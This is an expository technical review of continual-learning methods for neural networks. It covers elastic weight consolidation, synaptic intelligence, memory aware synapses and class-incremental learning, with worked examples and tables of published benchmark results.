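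An example with a single weight shows the problem. Suppose tasks A, B and C have losses ½(θ − 0)², ½(θ − 2)² and ½(θ − 4)², which are lowest at θ = 0, 2 and 4. Training on all three together would give the average, 2. After task A, the weight is 0. Training on B with a penalty anchored at 0 then moves it to 1, which is already a compromise between A and B.

For task C, the original method uses one penalty anchored at 0 and another at 1, and the weight ends up at about 1.67 instead of 2. Task A affects the weight twice, once directly and once through the compromise at 1, so in effect it counts three times as much as B. Merging the two penalties into one, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest is possible, gives the same result.

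Applying the Laplace approximation consistently gives a different rule. After task B, it uses only one penalty, anchored at the latest weights, with an importance equal to the sum of the importances from A and B. In the example, the penalty is anchored at 1 and has an importance of 2. Training on task C then takes the weight to exactly 2, the correct value.

Huszár points out that experiments may never reveal the bias, because researchers can compensate for it by choosing a larger λ for later tasks. In the example, a λ of 0 for task A and 2 for task B would give the right answer with the original penalties. Kirkpatrick and colleagues responded with a letter titled "The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid", in which they defend the penalty by how well it works. Their defense is compatible with Huszár's objection, which is about whether the penalty follows from the Bayesian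 argument.

Experiments have not clearly settled how much the difference matters. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS was surprised that even a simple diagonal version of the consistent method beat EWC by a large margin in the paper on structured Laplace approximations. The reviewer considered the comparison unresolved. Methods like these can also differ in how they estimate curvature and how carefully researchers tune them, so the anchor may not explain the whole gap.

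Huszár also describes how to keep separate penalties without the bias, by correcting the centre of each one. In the example, the corrected centre for task B is 2, the best value for B alone. With separate penalties, a learner that returns to old data, as the Atari agent returned to old games, can replace that dataset's penalty with a new one instead of counting the same data again.

Most of the time a single penalty is enough, and this version is usually called online EWC. It stores one anchor and one running total of importance for each weight, however many tasks there have been. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) gives a common form of the update:

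new total = importance for the latest task + γ × previous total

With γ = 1, this is Huszár's sum. A smaller γ makes the protection of older tasks fade. If γ is 0.9, the first task's contribution falls to about 35% after ten more tasks, and if every task contributes equally, the total levels off at ten times one task's contribution instead of growing without limit. This should help with the stiffening that made EWC fail in the random-pattern test, but it also leaves old tasks more exposed to overwriting.

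EWC remains a standard baseline for research on catastrophic forgetting, although the original paper came with no official code. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) tested the online version on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each. At the best penalty strength, average accuracy after all five tasks was 84.9%, compared with 69.5% without a penalty. The network had a separate output layer for each task and was given the task identity, so each prediction was a choice between only two classes.

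## Synaptic intelligence and what its importance score measures

EWC calculates importance in a separate pass through the data after each task. Zenke and Laborieux find it hard to see how a real synapse could do this. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) proposed synaptic intelligence (SI), which instead builds up a score for each weight during training, using only quantities available at that weight. SI protects old tasks about as well as EWC does. Its score is meant to measure how much each weight contributed to learning the task, but later experiments suggest that SI works mainly for a different reason.

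### Adding up each weight's contribution

When a weight moves slightly, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the movement. With a gradient of −2, for example, a movement of +0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. SI adds up these amounts over the whole of training on a task:

ω_i = −Σ_t g_i(t) [θ_i(t+1) − θ_i(t)]

Here g_i(t) is the gradient for weight i at step t, and the bracket is the change in the weight during that step. The minus sign makes a fall in the loss count as a positive contribution. If the steps are tiny and the gradients exact, the contributions of all the weights add up to the total fall in the loss. Mathematicians call a sum like this, taken along a route, a path integral.

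A weight may contribute a lot simply because it started far from a good value. SI therefore divides the contribution by the square of the net distance the weight moved during the task, Δ_i:

Ω_i = ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero when a weight ends up where it started. The penalty during task B is c Σ Ω_i (θ_i − θ∗_A,i)², which is the EWC penalty with Ω_i as the importance and strength c in place of λ/2. As in online EWC, the program keeps one anchor and one running total of importance for each weight. It updates both at the end of each task and resets every ω_i to zero, so the task boundaries must be known.

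The distance is squared because the penalty is meant to stand in for the old loss. Zenke and colleagues wanted a parabola for each weight that is lowest at the weight's final value and whose height at the starting value equals the weight's contribution, ω_i. The parabola a(θ_i − θ∗_A,i)² has height aΔ_i² at the start, so a must be ω_i/Δ_i².

### The link to curvature

The two-weight example used for EWC also shows what the score measures under ideal conditions. Task A had the loss ½[100(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²]. Training from zero lowers this loss by 50.5, with θ₁ contributing 50 and θ₂ 0.5. Both weights move a distance of 1, so without ξ their scores are 50 and 0.5, half their curvatures of 100 and 1. With c = 1, the penalty equals task A's loss, as the EWC penalty did with λ = 1.

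If θ₁ had started at 0.9, it would have contributed only 0.5, the same as θ₂. But it would also have moved only 0.1, and 0.5 divided by 0.1² is again 50. Dividing by the squared distance removes the effect of the starting point.

Zenke and colleagues proved that this holds for any quadratic loss whose weights do not interact, if training takes very small steps along the exact gradient. If the weights do interact, the contributions are still proportional to curvature on average over random starting points. In a real network the curvature changes during training, so no simple formula connects the score to the final curvature. Zenke and colleagues still found that their score correlated with measures taken at the end of training, and suggested that this might explain why SI and EWC performed similarly.

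### The 2017 results

The first test was split MNIST, on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a separate output for each task. With SI, accuracy on the old tasks dropped only slightly instead of falling to chance. On ten tasks of permuted MNIST, a larger network with SI performed only slightly worse than one trained on all the tasks at once, and about as well as EWC did in published results.

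For a harder test, the researchers trained a convolutional network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then on five tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, a similar photo dataset with 100 classes. On every task except the last, SI gave higher accuracy than training without a penalty. On each of the five later tasks, the network trained with SI also matched or beat a network trained from scratch on that task alone. The separate networks seem to have overfitted these tasks, which had few examples per class.

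These were good results for 2017, although the CIFAR network was always given the task each image came from. They show that the penalty works but not why, since any score that identifies roughly the right weights could have produced them.

### One minibatch used twice

Computing the exact gradient requires every training example, so in practice each step uses a minibatch, a small random sample. The minibatch gradient is the exact gradient plus some noise. SI multiplies this gradient by the weight change it caused, so the same noise enters the product twice.

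Suppose that the true gradient for a weight is 1, the learning rate is 1, and the noise is +3 or −3 with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 9. The measured gradient is then 4 or −2, and the weight moves by −4 or +2. To a first approximation, the weight's real contribution to lowering the loss is the true gradient times the movement with the sign reversed, which is 4 or −2 and averages 1. SI uses the measured gradient instead and records 4 × 4 = 16 or (−2) × (−2) = 4, which averages 10.

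In general, the expected estimate is the square of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise. A weight with a true gradient of zero contributes nothing on average, but SI would still credit it with 9 at every step under the same noise.

Zenke and colleagues knew that noise would make the contributions too large, and recommended a smaller c to compensate. That works if noise inflates every weight's score by the same factor. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that noise matters much more than this remedy implies. On permuted MNIST, noise contributed five to six times as much to the total score as everything else did.

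A second, independent minibatch removes the error. One minibatch determines the movement and the other supplies the gradient for the score, so their noise cancels on average. In the example, the four equally likely products are 16, −8, −8 and 4, which average 1. Subtracting this unbiased score from the original leaves a score made only of noise, with an average of 9 in the example. Benzing trained networks with all three scores:

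| Score used in the penalty | Permuted MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Noise only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Unbiased | 96.3 | 72.5 |

The figures are average accuracies over all tasks, from three runs on MNIST and ten on CIFAR, with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points. Benzing chose the best penalty strength for each score separately, so the differences are not just due to penalties that were too strong or too weak.

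SI did worse with the unbiased score, which removes the noise, but no worse with the noise-only score. If SI worked by recording contributions, the unbiased score should have done best and the noise-only score should have failed.

### Why noise picks out important weights

Each training example produces its own gradient for a weight. Once a network has learned a task, these gradients nearly cancel and their average is close to zero, but the individual gradients can still be large. A weight that strongly affects the predictions gets large gradients, both positive and negative, while the gradient is always zero for a weight that never affects them.

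The average of the squared per-example gradients is the empirical Fisher, an approximation to the Fisher information that uses gradients for the observed labels only. When the per-example gradients mostly cancel, the variance of a minibatch gradient is roughly the empirical Fisher divided by the number of examples in the minibatch. The variance of the noise that distorts SI's estimate of contribution is therefore a rough measure of importance, similar to the one EWC uses.

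With Adam, the widely used variant of gradient descent in these experiments, SI comes closer to the square root of the Fisher information. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, v, and divides each step by √v. SI multiplies the gradient by the step, so each term in its sum is roughly the squared gradient over √v. Since the squared gradient is about v on average, the result is close to v/√v, or √v.

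This derivation assumes that noise dominates the gradient and that the sum over training behaves like Adam's running average. Benzing checked both assumptions. Across weights, the correlation between SI's score and √v was almost 1 on permuted MNIST and about 0.9 on the first CIFAR task. The correlation was weaker on later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty also affected how the weights moved. It returned to nearly 1 when Benzing weakened or removed the penalty.

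Dividing by squared distance, which is central to the original argument, mattered little on permuted MNIST. Zenke and colleagues set ξ to 0.1 there, and a weight would have to move by about 0.3 for Δ_i² to equal ξ. Benzing found that most weights moved so little that the denominator was almost exactly ξ, so SI divided nearly every contribution by the same number.

### A prediction about large batches

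Larger minibatches should improve SI if it depends on the contributions and make it worse if it depends on the noise, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise and should make the estimated contributions more accurate. In the earlier example, a minibatch eight times as large would cut the noise variance from 9 to 1.125 and the expected estimate from 10 to 2.125, much closer to the correct value of 1.

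When Benzing increased the minibatch size from 256 to 2,048 examples, accuracy with SI fell from 97.2% to 96.2% on permuted MNIST and from 74.4% to 70.0% on split CIFAR.

Larger minibatches also change training in other ways, so this drop alone would not show that SI's importance score was the cause. Benzing therefore tested a method called second-order synapses, which uses √v as the importance score. For large minibatches, it squares the difference between two minibatch gradients, which cancels the true gradient and leaves only noise. With 2,048 examples, this method reached 97.1% on permuted MNIST and 74.4% on split CIFAR, almost the same as with 256. The networks could evidently still learn and retain the tasks, so SI's score caused the drop.

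### Memory aware synapses

A third method, memory aware synapses (MAS), starts from the network's output instead of its loss. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) objected in *Memory Aware Synapses* that SI can underestimate the importance of weights in an extensively trained network, because those weights may be essential yet hardly move during the next task. The two-weight example shows this effect once ξ is included. With ξ = 0.1, θ₁ scores about 45 if it starts at 0 but only 4.5 if it starts at 0.9, although its curvature is 100 in both cases.

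MAS ignores the history of training and asks how much the trained network's output would change if a weight moved slightly:

Ω_i = average over x of | ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θ_i |

Here f(x) is the list of outputs for an example x, and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. The vertical bars remove the sign, so increases and decreases do not cancel. The penalty has the same form as in SI.

The formula contains no labels, so MAS can calculate importance from any examples the network receives after training. A weight's importance therefore depends on which examples someone wants the network to keep performing well on. Aljundi and colleagues trained a network on eight image-recognition tasks, starting with identifying flowers, and calculated importance from a single kind of flower. By the end of the sequence, accuracy had fallen by 2% on that flower and by 8% on flowers in general. Accuracy on the last task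 was 84%, compared with 69% when the penalty protected everything.

Aljundi and colleagues also compared the methods on four pairs of tasks involving flowers, birds and indoor scenes, using a network already trained on many photographs. Without a penalty, learning the second task lowered accuracy on the first by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The average drop was 1.7 points with SI, 1.2 with EWC and 0.8 with MAS. All three penalties prevented most of the forgetting, and the differences between them were comparatively small.

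A simplified version of MAS treats each layer separately. For a common type of unit, the importance of a connection is then proportional to the product of the activity at its two ends, averaged over examples. This resembles Hebb's rule, the idea in neuroscience that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. But this version of MAS uses the product to determine which weights should resist change, rather than which should become stronger. It was also less accurate than the full method, with about 3% forgetting on average compared with 1%.

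### Three scores with a common basis

EWC was designed to measure how sensitive a network's predictions are to each weight, SI how much each weight contributed to learning, and MAS how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight. Benzing argues that all three actually measure the Fisher information or its square root.

When a network classifies its training images confidently, one predicted probability is close to 1 and dominates the sum of squares used by MAS. The MAS score is then roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the log probability, while the Fisher information averages the square of the same gradient. If one weight's gradients are typically three times as large as another's, its MAS score will be about three times as large and its Fisher information nine times as large. MAS should therefore follow the square root of the Fisher information, and Benzing found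 correlations between the two of about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and nearly 1 on split CIFAR.

The square root makes the penalty less selective. Weights with Fisher information of 100 and 1 would have scores of 10 and 1. Benzing knew of no theoretical reason to prefer the square root in these experiments, and using it made little practical difference. The Fisher information gave 97.1% on permuted MNIST and 73.1% on split CIFAR, its square root gave 97.1% and 73.5%, and MAS gave 97.3% and 73.7%. Ranking the weights in roughly the right order seems to matter more than their exact scores, at least on benchmarks like these.

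Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, provide further evidence that gradients gathered during training can replace a separate calculation at the end, as Zenke and colleagues had hoped. For the importance values in EWC, they used Adam's running average v, which is already available when training ends, although it does not measure contributions. Accuracy was 94.5% on permuted MNIST, compared with 94.6% for the usual calculation, and 75.3% on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, compared with 76.0%. The penalty strength had to be adjusted. With the value chosen for the usual calculation, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 61.5%.

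### What remains of the contribution story

Benzing's unbiased score, which records real contributions, reached 96.3% accuracy on permuted MNIST, while a penalty that treated all weights equally reached about 88%. This fits the analysis of quadratic losses, in which a weight's contribution divided by the squared distance it moved gives the curvature. A method based on real contributions could therefore work, but those contributions do not explain most of SI's success in practice.

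It also gives a misleading picture of what would make SI fail. SI's score depends heavily on how the network is trained, although a contribution to a fall in the loss sounds like a property of the task. Longer training adds more terms to the sum, so a task with a small dataset may get too little protection if the network makes fewer updates on it. The score also changes with the optimizer. Benzing points out that if each step divided the gradient by its average square, instead of by the square root of that average as Adam does, every weight would get about the same score, and SI could no longer distinguish between them.

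Noise can also come from the data. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, trained networks to recognise emotions from electrical recordings of the brain, learning from one person after another. Muscle movements and poor electrode contact make such recordings very noisy. Smaller minibatches raised both the variance of the gradients and SI's summed contributions, and the two were correlated at 0.94 and 0.91 on two datasets. This shows that the scores grew overall, but not that the wrong weights gained most, and a lower c could offset a uniform increase. After the last person, average accuracy with SI was 33.7% on one dataset, compared with 29.7% without a penalty, and 50.9% on the other, compared with 52.4%.

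The best-supported part of the biological comparison is that a synapse could compute its own importance score. Zenke and Laborieux note that under plain gradient descent, SI's sum depends only on the squares of the weight's own changes, which a synapse could in principle track. But this sum would not show what the synapse had contributed. A synapse that many experiences had pushed strongly in both directions would get a very high score even if it ended up where it began. Zenke and colleagues did not claim that biological synapses work like those in their model.

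Another hypothesis about biological synapses fits Benzing's results better. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* describes the idea that a synapse keeps an "error bar" on its strength and changes less when the error bar is small. In the derivation of EWC, high Fisher information corresponds to a small error bar. SI's score could then be a rough record of how precisely past experience has determined a weight, although SI's success in artificial networks is not evidence that real synapses keep such a record.

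## Learning new classes when old weights are protected

EWC and SI can keep a network good at telling zeros from ones while it learns to tell twos from threes. But even perfect protection of the old weights would not train the network to tell ones from twos, because those digits never appear in the same stage of training. A network that has to name any digit must be able to make that distinction.

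### Three versions of split MNIST

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) pointed out in *Three scenarios for continual learning* that a network trained on split MNIST's five pairs of digits can be tested in three ways, and that a method may pass one test and fail another.

| Version | Does the network know the pair? | Question about an image of a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Is it a 2 or a 3? |
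| Domain-incremental | No | Is it even or odd? |
| Class-incremental | No | Which of the ten digits is it? |

All three versions use the same training images. In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity at test time. In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the task's identity, but it doesn't need it because every task has the same possible answers. In class-incremental learning, each task adds new answers, and the network must choose among the answers from all tasks so far.

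Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, give an everyday example of each type. Someone learning several musical instruments always knows which one to play. Someone learning to drive in different weather faces the same problem under changing conditions. But someone who learns about cats and dogs, and later about cows and horses, should also be able to tell a cat from a cow.

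EWC and SI had their early successes in the two easier versions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on shuffled digits, a domain-incremental problem, and Zenke and colleagues tested SI on photographs, a task-incremental one.

### The same digits with and without protection

Van de Ven and Tolias used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units and trained it for 2,000 steps on each pair. It had separate outputs for each pair in the task version, two shared outputs in the domain version and one output per digit in the class version. The table gives average accuracy over all five pairs at the end of training, from 20 runs with different random seeds.

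| Method | Task-incremental (%) | Domain-incremental (%) | Class-incremental (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
| EWC | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| SI | 99.09 | 65.36 | 19.99 |
| Generative replay | 99.50 | 95.72 | 90.79 |
| Joint training | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |

Joint training uses the data from every pair so far. In generative replay, a second network learns to produce images like the earlier ones, and a saved copy of the main network labels them. The main network then trains on these images alongside the new digits, so the method doesn't need to store old images.

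In the task version, EWC closed about nine tenths of the gap between no protection and joint training. In the domain version, where guessing would score 50%, EWC gained less than five percentage points over no protection. The standard errors were about two points each, so chance could explain this gain.

In the class version, the networks scored about 20% with or without a penalty. A network would get that score if it classified almost every image from the last pair correctly and every other image incorrectly.

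A badly chosen penalty strength does not explain this. Van de Ven and Tolias tried a wide range of strengths and picked those that gave the highest accuracy on the test images from all five pairs. As they point out, a real continual learner could not do this, so the choice favoured the penalties. Some of the chosen strengths were several orders of magnitude larger than usual. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients almost vanish by the end of training, which makes the Fisher information tiny.

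In the class version, a network that replayed only one stored example of each old digit outperformed networks trained with any of the penalties, but it needed far more examples to match generative replay.

The shuffled digits gave a similar result. EWC scored 94.31% over ten shuffles when the network only had to identify the digit. When it had to identify both the digit and the shuffle, EWC scored 25.04%, compared with 17.26% without protection and 92.19% with generative replay.

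### Four points and a frozen layer

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, reduce the problem to four points, each with two coordinates. Their classifier is a single linear layer with two weights for each class. It multiplies each weight by the matching coordinate, adds the two products to get the class's score, and picks the class with the highest score.

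The first stage has the points X₀ = (−1, 1), in class 0, and X₁ = (1, 1), in class 1. The weights A₀ = (−1, 0) and A₁ = (1, 0) classify both correctly, since each point scores 1 for its own class and −1 for the other. Lesort and colleagues then freeze both sets of weights, which protects them more strictly than any finite penalty could.

The second stage has X₂ = (0, −2), in class 2, and X₃ = (−3, −2), in class 3. The new weights A₂ = (1, 2) and A₃ = (−1, 3) separate these two points. X₂ scores −4 for class 2 and −6 for class 3, while X₃ scores −7 and −3. But X₀ now scores 4 for class 3 and still only 1 for class 0, so the classifier puts it in class 3 even though the old weights have not changed.

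You might object that this training was careless. X₃ scores 3 for class 0, so the classifier gets the new points wrong too once all four classes compete. Training could correct that, because the new points are available and the frozen weights can score them. Suppose, then, that training must classify X₂ and X₃ correctly against all four classes. With A₂ = (0, −1), at least two choices of A₃ will do it:

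| Point | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 if A₃ = (−3, 0) | Class 3 if A₃ = (−1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| X₁ | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| X₃ | 3 | −3 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

With A₃ = (−1, −0.5), the classifier gets all four points right. With A₃ = (−3, 0), it gets both new points right but puts X₀ in class 3. A full solution therefore exists even with the old weights frozen, but the second-stage data are not enough to identify it. Training would tend towards the wrong choice, (−3, 0), because it has the lower loss. The correct class leads by 2 for X₂ and 6 for X₃ with that choice, but by only 1 for each with (−1, −0.5).

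The same problem arises in a deep network, where the last layer scores a list of features φ(x) that the earlier layers compute from the image x. For every old image x of class i, and every new class j, the network needs

A_i · φ(x) > A_j · φ(x)

where the dot stands for the same multiplying and adding as before. During the first stage, class j has no trained weights to test. During the second stage, x is no longer available. At neither stage can training check the inequality, so it holds only by luck.

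The features a network learns can also be wrong for the full problem. Lesort and colleagues imagine a network that first learns to tell white cats from black cats, then white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough for both stages, so neither would make the network learn the features that distinguish a white cat from a white dog, and a penalty would preserve its reliance on colour.

Lesort and colleagues tested this on ten classes each of digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. When the network knew which set an image came from, EWC and two other methods of protecting weights did much better than no protection. When it had to choose among all 30 classes, all three did little better than no protection. One of them, a version of EWC that accounts for some interactions between weights, did somewhat better than the other two, but it was unstable and remained far behind replay with 100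 stored images per class. Lesort and colleagues tuned the penalties for the easier test and reused them for the harder one, so their comparison is less favorable to these methods than van de Ven and Tolias's.

### Why the Bayesian argument does not rescue the penalty

This failure seems to contradict the derivation of EWC, in which the posterior after task A contains everything about A that matters for learning task B. An exact posterior would solve the problem because it would carry the missing information about the old points. It would cover the weights of every output, including those for classes still to come, and would give a low probability to any A₃ that scored X₀ too highly.

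EWC's approximation loses this information. Suppose all ten outputs are active from the start. Training on zeros and ones drives the predicted probabilities of the other eight digits towards zero. Small changes to the weights of those eight outputs barely affect the predictions, so the Fisher information for those weights is close to zero. EWC therefore barely penalizes changes to them, even though a large change could make the network classify every zero as a three.

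Van de Ven and colleagues kept all ten outputs active throughout, because the Bayesian interpretation requires it. EWC still scored only 20.64% on the class version of split MNIST, and SI scored 21.20%. A more accurate estimate of curvature near the old solution would not help much, since the true curvature for those weights is tiny there.

In the domain version, by contrast, the network already uses every output during the first stage, so an importance score can reflect how each one affects the old answers. Better protection could in principle raise EWC's 63.95% there, but in the class version the learner also needs some record of what the old classes look like.

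Van de Ven and colleagues suggest two ways to use such a record. Replay lets the network compare old and new classes during training. Template-based classification makes the comparison when there is an image to classify, by finding the class whose template fits it best. A template can be as simple as the average features of a class. One method they tested trained a separate generative model for each digit and chose the digit whose model fitted the image best. It scored 93.82% on split MNIST and stored no images, although the generative models needed extra network capacity.

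### When the network knows the task

Class-incremental learning is a demanding test, and many uses of a network do not require it. If the user or the setting always identifies the task, the network never has to distinguish between classes from different tasks, such as a one and a two.

But when the task is known, forgetting is easy to avoid by giving each task its own network. Van de Ven and colleagues divided a fixed number of weights among separate small networks and compared them with one shared network of the same total size, trained with either the EWC or SI penalty. On split MNIST, the separate networks scored 99.57%, EWC 99.06% and SI 99.20%. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each, the separate networks scored 76.83%, EWC 76.34% and SI 74.84%. A penalty is therefore worth using here only if sharing weights has some other advantage, such as letting one task help with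 the next.

A program could instead try to infer the task from the image and then use that task's outputs. But van de Ven and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that recognising the task is itself a class-incremental problem, because the program has to distinguish between tasks it never saw together. In the Atari experiments, the screen models that recognised each game worked much like templates, so they provided the information for comparing games, and the penalty did not.

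### Starting from pretrained features

A network trained on a huge variety of images may already have features that separate classes it hasn't yet learned. Developers can then freeze those features and add a simple description of each new class.

*TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) did this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. For each class, the researchers kept the number of training images, the mean of their lists and a matrix describing how the lists vary around that mean, then discarded the images. To classify a new image, they combined its fit to these statistics with its match to text descriptions of the classes.

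After ten stages, accuracy was 81.67% on a collection of scenes and 64.63% on types of aircraft. The best of three replay methods, each storing 20 images per class, scored 77.09% and 63.43%. All runs used the same ordering of the classes, so the small lead on aircraft might not hold for another ordering. With text descriptions alone, CLIP scored 72.14% on the scenes but only 18.48% on the aircraft, so the result does not simply reflect classes that CLIP could already recognize.

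Pretrained features make the class-incremental problem much easier, but they do little for importance penalties. In Wang and colleagues' method, the image network never changes, so it has no weights to protect, and the method compares classes using stored statistics. When van de Ven and colleagues gave every method frozen early layers, pretrained on ten other classes of photographs, EWC still scored only 8.24% on the class-incremental version of CIFAR-100, compared with 7.71% for training without protection and 49.78% for joint training. A set of generative models, one for each class, reached 46.83% with the same frozen layers.

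The approach also depends on how broad the pretraining was. *CI-CBM* (2026) notes that methods which adapt a frozen network with small learned prompts need a strong pretrained network, and tend to do worse if that network was trained only on the first stage's data. For measurements recorded over time, *TRACE* (2026) found that frozen features generally worked better when pretraining had covered more classes.

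*Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2025) reports CIFAR-100 results for a method that freezes the network's features after the first training stage. The method's final accuracy was 62.39% when that stage contained 50 of the 100 classes, but only 37.82% when it contained ten.

Outside classification, pretraining can make ordinary sequential training work surprisingly well. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained pretrained robot-control models on one task after another and found that they were only slightly less successful on the training tasks than models that learned them all together. Extra training on the weakest tasks closed the gap. Such models do not have to choose among a growing list of classes, so this result is evidence about forgetting but provides little evidence about comparing old classes with new ones.

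### When replay is not allowed

Replay does well in all three versions of split MNIST, but it isn't always an option. Privacy rules may forbid keeping old data, such as patients' scans, and a large collection takes up storage. Repeated training on old data also uses computing time, although van de Ven and colleagues note that a small amount of replay can be enough, since keeping an ability usually requires less training than acquiring it.

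Using generated images avoids the need to store real ones, but a powerful generator also takes up storage, and Honda warns that it may reproduce sensitive images from its training data. The generator can also fail on more complex images. In van de Ven and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of generative replay scored 90.35% on digits but only 9.67% on the class version of CIFAR-100.

Honda keeps only summary statistics of each old class and a copy of the previous network. During each new stage, it alters some of the new images until the previous network's features for them are close to the mean of an old class. The updated network then learns to match the previous network's old-class outputs on these altered images. They serve as rough substitutes for the missing old images, though to a person they look like the new images with added noise.

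Without pretraining, this method reached 57.94% on CIFAR-100 after ten stages of ten classes, compared with 78.69% for joint training. On 100 classes of larger photographs, it reached 62.88%, compared with 85.39% for joint training. These were the best results among the methods Honda compared, yet both were more than 20 points below joint training. In 2025, the ban on stored examples still lowered accuracy substantially, at least for networks that started from scratch.

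EWC did much worse on the same kind of test. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) reports 30.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after ten stages and 17.0% after twenty, and *EFC++* (2025) reports nearly the same, 31.17% and 17.37%. *LibContinual* (2025), which tested methods on a continuous stream of data, reports 10.00% for EWC on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the same as guessing.

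The failure is not always total. The networks that scored about 31% could still pick out some old classes from the full hundred, since a network that recognised only the ten most recent classes could score at most 10%. How much survives seems to depend heavily on the training recipe. One older method that stores no examples had a final score on ten-stage CIFAR-100 of 32.80% in *EFC++* and 49.19% in Honda's experiments, so EWC's 31% can be compared only roughly with Honda's 58%.

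Poor importance scores may account for part of EWC's shortfall. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) tests corrected scores in the same setting, without stored examples.

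## Errors in the importance estimate and recent repairs

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects the right weights only if its importance scores are accurate, and often they aren't. Many implementations calculate a crude substitute for the Fisher information. Examples that the network has learned well hardly affect the scores. A single score per weight also can't describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to others. Researchers have partly fixed each of these errors, but even a perfect Fisher information matrix would describe the loss on the old task only near the old weights.

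### Five ways to calculate the Fisher information

The exact Fisher information needs a separate gradient for every answer the network might give to every old example, so 50,000 images with 100 possible classes need five million gradients. The original EWC paper did not specify how to do the calculation, and programmers have filled the gap in different ways. Van de Ven compares five of them:

- The exact calculation includes every possible answer to every old example.
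- A cheaper version does the same for a random subset of the examples, here 500.
- The sampled Fisher uses one answer per example, drawn at random according to the predicted probabilities. It is correct on average but noisier.
- The empirical Fisher uses only the observed label.
- The batched Fisher also uses observed labels, but it combines the gradients of a whole minibatch before squaring them.

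The batched version probably exists because PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build their networks, normally returns only the combined gradient of a minibatch. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, calculate importance this way, so van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common version in the literature.

Averaging the gradients in a minibatch before squaring them makes the importance estimate much smaller, because the gradients of different examples nearly cancel by the end of training. With 128 examples in a minibatch, the square of the average gradient is about 1/128 of the empirical Fisher, so λ has to be about 128 times larger to give the same penalty. Van de Ven found that the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version.

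The table gives average accuracy over five tasks in task-incremental learning, at the best λ for each version, from 30 runs with different random seeds.

| Calculation | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Training time, CIFAR-10 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
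| Batched | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No protection | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

Split MNIST is too easy to reveal differences between the versions. On split CIFAR-10, the exact calculation scored 1.5 percentage points higher than the batched one, about a tenth of its gain over no protection. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so if the runs were independent, the difference is less than twice its standard error, though van de Ven calls the advantage substantial. The exact calculation on 500 examples took no longer than the batched one and scored 1.2 points higher, which is the most useful result for someone short of computing time.

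The shift in λ probably does more damage in practice than the loss of accuracy at the best λ. Copying a λ from a paper that used the batched Fisher into a program that uses the exact one could result in a penalty a hundred times too strong, which would make it hard for the network to learn anything new. Copying in the other direction would leave the old task almost unprotected. Van de Ven suspects that many published results for EWC are lower than they need to be.

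### Why well-learned examples barely count

A classification network gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With the standard loss, the gradient at each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradients for all the weights are computed from these differences, so they are usually tiny when the differences are tiny.

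This table shows what one example contributes at the logit of the correct class:

| Confidence in the correct class | Squared gradient for the observed label | Exact Fisher term |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |

By this measure, an example at 60% confidence counts 1,600 times as much as one at 99% in the empirical Fisher, and about 24 times as much in the exact Fisher. The exact term at 99% is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99². Almost all of it comes from the second part, which covers the 1% chance of a different answer, where the gradient would be large. The empirical Fisher omits that answer when the observed label is the one the network expects.

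The empirical Fisher and the exact Fisher would agree if the network were wrong once in every hundred times that it was 99% confident. But a network that has memorised its training examples is almost never wrong about them, and the relative difference between the two calculations grows as the network becomes more confident. This weakens a common defence of the empirical Fisher, described by van de Ven, that the two should give similar results because a well-trained network's predictions approach the true labels.

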